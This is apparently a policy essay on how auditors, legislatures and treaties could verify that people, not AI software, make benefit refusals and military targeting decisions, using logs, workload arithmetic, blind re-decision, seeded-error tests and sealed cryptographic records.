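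Dutch auditors asked agencies about their AI systems and compared the answers with the public register. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), 70 government bodies reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5 percent, or about 22, were in the register. Many of the missing systems were experiments or internal tools. The number of unregistered systems may be higher, because the bodies supplied the count themselves, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The auditors also warned that agencies have an incentive to rate their systems as minimal risk to avoid stricter requirements. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient, according to PrivacyWeb's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland*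 (2025).

Even a complete inventory would miss staff who use general chatbots without permission. A caseworker can photograph a claimant's file, ask a chatbot on her own phone whether to refuse, and type the answer into the agency's system. GAO (2026) lists this "shadow AI" among the risks in the strategy for its own staff. It is a serious gap for a function ban because a chatbot can perform the whole excluded function.

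### Signed statements

A law could require the head of an agency to certify each year that people, not software, decided every refusal. This makes someone ask whether that is true, and it deters a manager who knows it is not, at least if a false statement carries a penalty.

A signed statement doesn't help when the person who signs it is mistaken. The Small Business Administration had used a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, according to FedScoop, but its officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published its first inventory in March 2026. If the law had required a signed statement in 2022, an official could have signed a false one in good faith. The acting chair of the humanities endowment could have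 done the same, because nobody had told him that ChatGPT had sorted the grants.

Vendors' assurances can also be hard to verify. New York's prison service uses AI to monitor inmates' phone calls. The vendor said its measures reduced bias, but state auditors could not verify this, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The prison service had no plan for measuring the system's error rate, so it had nothing to check the vendor's claim against.

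A more useful statement would come from the reviewer and cover one file. She could list the documents she read and say whether she had consulted any AI tool, including one on her own phone. A reviewer who relied on a chatbot would then have to lie about something specific to hide it. But the benefits agency's reviewers would have to complete 12,000 of these statements a month, and they would soon be filling them in without thinking.

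### System logs

A log is a record that software keeps of its own operation. A good one would show when the program produced each recommendation, which documents the reviewer opened, how long she kept them open and whether she changed the outcome. A log showing that a reviewer refused an application without opening any documents is close to direct proof of a breach. Evidence that she opened a document is weaker proof of compliance, because she may not have read it.

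An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. In 2026 Dutch auditors checked 50 risks in the system the customs service uses to choose which shipments of strategic goods, such as military items, to inspect. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) reports that the system met none of the standards for IT management, including those on access, logging and software changes. Unauthorised people might have been able to change the system, and nobody could have found out who had done so or when. The same auditors' earlier report, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), describes similar weaknesses. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

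Sometimes an agency doesn't record the information auditors need to check whether people are making the decisions. Dutch police use software called iTrechter to search data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for suspicious behaviour. When the software reports a match, officers choose whether to follow it up, and one match is not enough for them to use their powers. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* found that the police controlled most of the risks well but do not monitor what the matches lead to. Nobody can therefore calculate how many matches officers follow up or how many of those turn out to be correct. Officers may well be using their own judgment, but the police have no figures to show whether they are.

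The auditors told parliament in written answers that parts of the software are so old that the police could not always show that it was secure. They also said that about half of the search profiles examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

Logs also cover only the systems that produce them. An agency could record visits to chatbot websites from office computers, but not what a reviewer does on her own phone.

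### Workload arithmetic

An auditor needs only the number of decisions and the hours staff had for them to calculate the average time per decision. Both figures are often available from payroll records and published statistics, which are hard to falsify. The benefits agency's ten reviewers each have 120 hours a month for this work, so together they have 1,200 hours for 12,000 files, an average of six minutes per file.

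The average limits how many files could have been reviewed properly. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviewers could have done at most 3,600, and at least 8,400 people did not get one. An agency might object that many files are simple. If 10,000 of them need only a minute because the applicant missed a deadline, the reviewers have 31 minutes for each of the other 2,000. The auditor would have to check whether 10,000 files were that simple. The calculation is enough by itself to show inadequate review only when the average is too short for any file, such as four seconds.

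The 60 changed outcomes, an override rate of 0.5 percent, also do not show what share of the program's mistakes the reviewers caught. The program may have made 60 mistakes and the reviewers found them all, or it may have made 1,200 and they found one in twenty, in which case 1,140 people lost benefits they were entitled to.

### Blind re-decision

To tell these cases apart, the auditor can take a random sample of refusals, remove the program's recommendation and the reviewer's notes, and ask experienced officials to decide the files again. If they re-decide 600 of the 11,940 refusals issued in a month and would have approved 17, the estimated error rate is 2.8 percent, or about 340 wrong refusals a month, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 210 to 540.

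This method finds wrong refusals whatever their cause, including an undeclared chatbot. But it measures the quality of the decisions and does not identify who made them. If the program is very accurate and the reviewers never look at a file, the officials will find almost no errors, even though the agency is breaking the law.

Two careful officials can also disagree on a question such as whether a jobseeker made "reasonable efforts". The auditor could have two people decide each file independently and count an error only when both disagree with the agency. At 20 minutes per person per file, 600 files would take 400 hours, a third of the reviewers' monthly time, so an agency could do this once a year but not every month.

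Missing records limit the method too. Dutch auditors re-examined 20 files in which tax officials had agreed payment plans with people in debt. They checked whether officials had taken account of each person's repayments to other creditors, which a July 2025 rule change allowed. Officials had done so adequately in 11 files. In three, the plan did not seem to fit the person's means and officials had not clearly explained why. In the other six, the auditors could not tell, because nobody had calculated or recorded what the person could afford.

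People made those decisions, and the auditors could see the outcomes, but an audit of machine refusals would face the same difficulty. If 30 percent of the files lack the facts behind the decision, the auditor cannot re-decide those files. The sample was also small. Three doubtful files in a random sample of 20 would be consistent with a true rate of doubtful files between about 5 and 36 percent.

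### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, an auditor plants known wrong recommendations among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Of the six methods, only this one tests the reviewers directly, because the auditor knows the right answers in advance. Auditors use the same technique on other public services. The Post-Journal's *Comptroller raises issues domestic violence hotline* (2026) reports that New York's Comptroller had staff make 25 test calls to the state's domestic violence hotline and found that too many calls went unanswered or were left waiting too long.

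At the benefits agency, the auditor prepares 200 files for fictional people. In each, the program recommends a refusal that a reviewer could recognise as wrong from the documents. For example, it might apply the income limit for a family of four when the file shows five people. The auditor spreads the files over a month and across all ten reviewers, and blocks the system from sending letters or counting the results in official statistics. At six minutes a file, the test takes about 20 hours of the reviewers' time in total.

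The reviewers catch 30 of the 200, or 15 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 20 percent. An auditor may draw several conclusions:

- The reviewers let through most errors of the kind she planted, somewhere between 80 and 90 percent of them.
- They are not changing files at random. They change 0.5 percent of ordinary files, so random changes would have corrected about one planted file, not 30.
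- The program probably makes many more than 60 mistakes a month. If it made only 60, reviewers who catch 15 percent would have corrected about nine.
- If all 60 changes were right, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the program made about 400 wrong recommendations and about 340 of them became wrong refusals. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 240 to 540 wrong refusals.

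The last estimate closely matches the one from blind re-decision. If re-decision had found no errors in the 600 files, the two results would conflict, most likely because the planted errors were harder to spot than the program's real ones. An auditor who has the resources for both methods should therefore use both.

She cannot conclude that any particular applicant was entitled to the benefit, or that all ten reviewers are careless. Each reviewer received about 20 planted files, so two good reviewers who caught 15 each could account for all 30. The results for a single reviewer are also less certain, since one who caught none of her 20 could still have a true catch rate of up to about 14 percent.

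Whether the agency broke the law depends on the influence threshold and on how the law describes the human act. Under a law that requires meaningful human involvement, as Britain's does, a catch rate of 15 percent is strong evidence of a breach, because the program in effect decided most of the files it got wrong. Under Virginia's law on sentencing, which requires only that the right person make the decision, the same result would prove very little. If a law forbids any use of software in a refusal, the auditor does not need the test, because the log shows that the program recommended all 12,000 refusals.

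The test can overstate how carefully reviewers normally work. They may recognise planted files, perhaps because the addresses look odd, and take more care with them. Staff who know that tests happen may read every file more carefully, though this also protects applicants. An outside auditor, not the agency, should choose the planted errors and keep them secret.

A high catch rate would not prove that people did the work. A current chatbot could easily spot the wrong income limit, so a reviewer who pasted every file into one might score 90 percent. The auditor could hide a made-up reference number in a planted document, in text that software can read but a person cannot see on the screen. If the number turned up in the reviewer's notes, software had read the file. This would not catch a reviewer who photographed the screen, but asking reviewers the next day to explain a few of their decisions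 might.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

The audit that comes closest to checking a ban is the bias audit New York City requires for automated hiring and promotion tools. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had the audit done and provided the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, notes that it covers city agencies as well as private employers. The ban is conditional, because an employer that meets the requirements may leave the decision almost entirely to the tool.

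The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that ranks the score second among its criteria therefore does not need an audit. If a company's website has no bias audit, an inspector cannot tell from the website whether the company is breaking the law or uses no covered tool.

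The State Comptroller's office examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had reviewed the bias audits published by 32 companies and found one problem. To check the department's work by re-decision, the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

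The department's choice of companies may have hidden more violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department found the 32 companies through publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits. This left out companies that had published nothing, where an inspector would expect the worst breaches.

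The department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers were complying. The department agreed to fix the routing and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, among other changes. It refused to research why complaints were so few or to look systematically for unreported violations.

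### Audits of bans and audits of disclosure

Few of these audits tested a prohibition of any kind.

| Audit | Kind of rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Disclosure | Missing or inaccurate entries at many agencies |
| New York State agencies, 2025 | Duty of care under a state AI policy | No inventory; no periodic reviews at any of the four agencies |
| New York City, follow-up in 2026 | Earlier recommendations on managing AI | All three only partly carried out |
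| New York City's hiring-tool law, 2025 | Conditional ban | One breach found by the city, at least 17 potential ones by auditors |
| Nine Dutch algorithms, 2022 | Duty of care | Three met all the basic requirements |
| Dutch customs and police software, 2026 | Duty of care | Customs met no IT standards; police controlled most risks |
| Dutch payment plans, 2026 | Rule on how officials decide | 11 of 20 files adequate, three doubtful, six impossible to assess |

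None of these audits tested a function ban. The payment-plan audit is the best model for one, though it did not involve AI, because the auditors checked each case file to see whether officials had taken a specific step. An auditor could check in the same way whether an official had confirmed an applicant's income before refusing the application. In the AI audits, auditors mostly checked whether agencies had policies, lists and controls, but an agency with all of these could still let a program make every decision.

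DiNapoli said in 2025 that he would propose a bill requiring regular, independent audits of how state agencies govern, develop and use AI. To enforce a ban through such audits, the law would also have to require agencies to keep logs and let auditors plant test files in the live queue. Agencies and unions would probably object to the deception, and to managers using the results to discipline individual reviewers. The law could prevent that use by giving the agency only the overall catch rate. The auditor could not tell the agency which reviewers needed help, but if eight out of ten missed nearly all the test files, the more likely cause would be the six minutes they have for each file.

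## Verifying human control of weapons

Human control is harder to check in weapons than in benefits decisions because most of the evidence is secret. An auditor at a benefits agency can open its files, count its staff hours and plant false cases in its queue. For weapons, Congress can at least order the Pentagon to keep records and hear about them in closed sessions. A foreign government has no such power and would have to work out from an attack itself whether a person had chosen the target.

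### What the bills would record

Senator Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4697, is the most specific. It requires each covered weapon to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are detailed enough for someone to review an attack afterwards and that identify the designated commander. Suppose an armed drone's software picks out a truck, an officer approves the target and the drone destroys it. A reviewer could find out which images led the software to the truck, how old they were, and that the officer approved the attack 40 seconds after opening the file.

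According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require records of the data and logic used to select targets. Liang's list does not include the operator's actions. With only the listed records, a reviewer could learn why the software picked a truck as a target but not whether an officer looked at it, which the reviewer would need to know to check compliance with a rule on human judgment.

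Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, leaves the content of the records to the Pentagon. It requires logging and record-keeping "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review", as appropriate to the application. But it covers more software than Schiff's bill, because its list of high-consequence uses includes recommending targets for lethal operations. Schiff's record-keeping duty applies only to weapon systems that use AI, and his bill exempts any system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets.

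A program like Maven, which proposes targets for officers to approve, would therefore probably fall outside the record-keeping duty in Schiff's bill. An officer might approve a thousand targets a day without the bill requiring any record. Schiff's bill describes the records best, so Congress would do better to combine its list of what they must contain with the wider coverage of Gillibrand's bill.

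### Who would read the records

Under both bills, the people who could examine the records work for the Pentagon. Schiff's bill requires that department personnel "with the necessary clearance level" be able to audit the technology and data sources in a weapon. Congress would receive the department's reports on its own conduct.

| Reader | S. 4697 (Schiff) | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon staff with clearance | The records | The logs |
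| Congressional committees | Reports every six months on major uses of AI and on weapons that do not comply | Notice of the first deployment in each category, notice of security incidents and a yearly briefing |
| Public | The Pentagon's AI ethics principles and any changes to them | The name and mission of any weapon that Congress approves by a vote |

Schiff's reports would have to assess the "effectiveness of human oversight" in significant operations, account for incidents that killed or injured civilians, and name each fielded weapon that the Secretary of Defense could not certify as compliant. But the Secretary decides what to certify, and may be reluctant to report failures because any weapon that failed an initial review of those in use would have to be withdrawn from use. Under the same passage, the Secretary would also send Congress any justification for "continued use" of the weapon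 in the meantime, so the drafters seem not to have decided whether use must stop.

Gillibrand's notice to Congress would identify the accountable human decision-makers and summarise the testing. It would be due only before the first deployment of a category of application. If the Pentagon treated all target-recommendation software as one category, a single notice could cover every later program in that category.

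Her bill also requires the Secretary to tell Congress within seven days about certain incidents, most of which concern the security of the AI model, such as stolen software, corrupted training data or "unauthorized autonomous action". The Secretary could choose to report an officer who approved strikes without reading the files, but would not have to.

The committee's draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang. The repository would be good at revealing malfunctions, but if software recommended the wrong building, an officer approved it and the bomb hit it precisely, the department could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. Schiff's version is a little wider because it also covers "operational incidents", a term the bill does not define. Either repository would be more useful if it also recorded each time an officer rejected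 a recommendation and why.

### The test office

The committee's draft would require the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to ensure that autonomous weapons function as anticipated against enemies who adapt. Schiff's bill would also have the office run the incident repository, approve test plans and set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

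The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The committee's draft proposes a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the forces that use these weapons could grow while the office that tests them shrinks. The office would probably have to test fewer weapons or rely more on results from the military services and manufacturers. Congress could restore the money, but Schiff's bill gives the office new duties without authorising funds for them.

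Even a well-funded office might not test the operators, since Schiff's bill leaves that optional. The office could run a seeded-error test during an exercise by mixing wrong targets into the software's list. This is safer than doing so in a real operation, where an error the crew missed could lead to an airstrike. But crews in an exercise know that nobody will die and are probably less tired and frightened than crews at war, so the result would only suggest how they would behave in combat.

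### What secrecy prevents

There are good reasons to classify targeting records, which can show what a sensor detects and at what distance, or reveal that an intelligence agency has a source in a particular building. But secrecy keeps the records from most of the people who would look for mistakes. Members of Congress can read a classified report, but they cannot show it to an outside engineer or describe it to voters. The scholars who lost humanities grants learned about ChatGPT's role because a court ordered the government to produce its files, but the family of someone killed in an airstrike abroad is unlikely to get a targeting log that way.

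By late November the Pentagon had still published no findings on the Minab school strike. A law requiring good records would not have changed this unless it also required the department to publish something.

People inside the armed forces may be the only ones who know that an approval was a formality. Schiff's bill would let them report concerns about AI confidentially, and anonymously where appropriate, but confidentiality would not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". This limit is reasonable if it refers to the reporter's own misconduct, but if it refers to the misconduct being reported, an officer would lose confidentiality by reporting the kind of breach the bill is meant to prevent. The drafters should clarify which they mean.

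Congress could get around some of the secrecy by asking for summary statistics. An inspector from outside the chain of command, with the right clearance, could draw a random sample of approved targets and publish the median time per approval, the share of files in which the officer opened the original image, and the share of images more than a week old. The Pentagon might object that an enemy could learn even from these figures how fast its crews work. A short delay before publication would reduce that risk, and Congress would learn more from the figures than from a signed statement that humans remain in control.

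### Why other states cannot see the human

Arms-control treaties work best on things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. Human control of a weapon is much harder to observe. Two drones can carry the same camera, radio and warhead and differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval before it fires. Even if an inspector confirmed that setting, a software update could change it later the same day. If only doctrine keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, inspectors have no setting to check.

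An attack sometimes provides evidence that no person chose the target. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link and the drone then hits a truck that arrived after the link was cut, nobody can have selected that truck. The pace of an attack can also be evidence. If 20 operators launched 500 strikes in ten minutes, they had an average of 24 seconds for each. But the other side would seldom know how many operators there were, or whether they had picked some of the targets hours earlier.

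An army would find it even harder to prove that a person did choose. A person who approves every target without looking produces the same attacks as software that needs no approval. An army that wanted to hide its use of autonomous weapons could also program them to wait a few seconds before firing, as if a person were deciding.

### Sealed records

A treaty could give inspectors something to examine by requiring armies to seal a record of each attack. The scheme could work like this:

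1. The control station saves the sensor images, the target, the time and the operator's actions.
2. Software calculates a fingerprint of the file, known as a cryptographic hash. It is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, and with some random data added to the file it reveals practically nothing about the contents.
3. The army sends the fingerprint to a neutral body by the end of the day and keeps the file.
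4. If another state later disputes an attack, inspectors ask for the file, recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.

A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the day of the attack, but not that the record was true when it was made. Software could choose a target and then record that a captain had approved it.

Random checks would make forgery riskier. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks and forges the approval for 100 of them. Inspectors who ask for 20 files at random have an 88 percent chance of drawing at least one forgery. If they recognise only one forgery in four, their chance of catching any falls to about 40 percent. Asking for 100 files would raise it to about 92 percent.

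Forgery is the most serious objection to the scheme because this calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise forged records, which they may be unable to do. They could compare a file with satellite images, wreckage and the other side's radar data to help check where and when the attack happened, but none of this would reveal whether a captain had pressed a button. They could question the captain, but an army that forges records can also tell its officers what to say. Current AI could also produce a convincing log entry for every attack at almost no cost.

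Armies would also worry about exposing their tactics. A file would show an enemy what the sensors can see, what evidence crews accept and how quickly they decide. To limit this, an army could seal each part of the file separately, then reveal the time and the operator's actions but not the images. Inspectors could not then judge whether the operator had anything useful to look at. The number of fingerprints would also reveal how many attacks an army makes each day, so the army might add dummy files to hide the total.

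The objection that the scheme would slow weapons down is weaker. Sealing a file takes a fraction of a second and can happen after the attack. The operator's approval takes longer, but human control requires it whether or not anyone keeps records. A treaty could exempt defences against incoming missiles, as Schiff's bill does where there is no time for individual approvals and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury.

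Governments are unlikely to open their targeting files to an enemy during a war, so sealed records would be more useful afterwards, or when a neutral country wants to know who decided to hit its ship. An army that already kept the records described in Schiff's bill would need to add little except the fingerprints. Its own legislature could then inspect the original files, while other states would hold only the fingerprints, which they could use to check the files later.

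### The American and Chinese statements

The United States and China have made no arrangement of this kind, but their leaders have twice said that people should stay in control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed for the first time, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months before the meeting.

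The second statement followed a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

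The agreement Bessent described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but his wording is weaker than the 2024 wording. In 2024 humans were to *make* the decision, whereas in Bessent's account they need only be "involved" in decisions that the software makes, and a few seconds' glance might be enough. He also didn't define the word "major", so a single autonomous drone strike might not count. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

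The two governments also use different names for the technology. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In a binding agreement, this difference could start a dispute about whether an older targeting program was covered.

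Neither the United States nor China could check the 2024 promise directly, because satellites cannot show whether a person or an AI decides to launch a missile. If Congress banned AI from making that decision, China could learn something by reading the statute and following the hearings. The United States would rely mostly on its intelligence agencies and on what China chose to publish. Opponents of a ban can fairly say that it would bind the country whose compliance is easier to see.

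That objection is weaker for nuclear launch than for drones. A government that lets software launch nuclear weapons could be destroyed by an error, so it has a strong reason to keep the promise even if nobody checks. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and might therefore want a system that retaliates automatically. An army that breaks the promise on drones gains speed and resistance to jamming, and most of its mistakes kill other people. The 2026 statement therefore needs checking more than the 2024 one.

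For now, the most practical tool is the incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking", and report that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. If a drone hit a Chinese ship, Beijing could use the channel to ask whether a person had chosen the target. Beijing could not verify the answer, but a quick reply might still stop it from treating a malfunction as a deliberate attack. The announcements don't specify whether a weapon strike would count as an "incident", though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

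A treaty with inspectors looks unlikely soon. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's account into a joint text. The text could define what counts as a major operation, require a person to choose the target rather than merely be involved, and commit each side to preserve its records of any strike that the other asks about.
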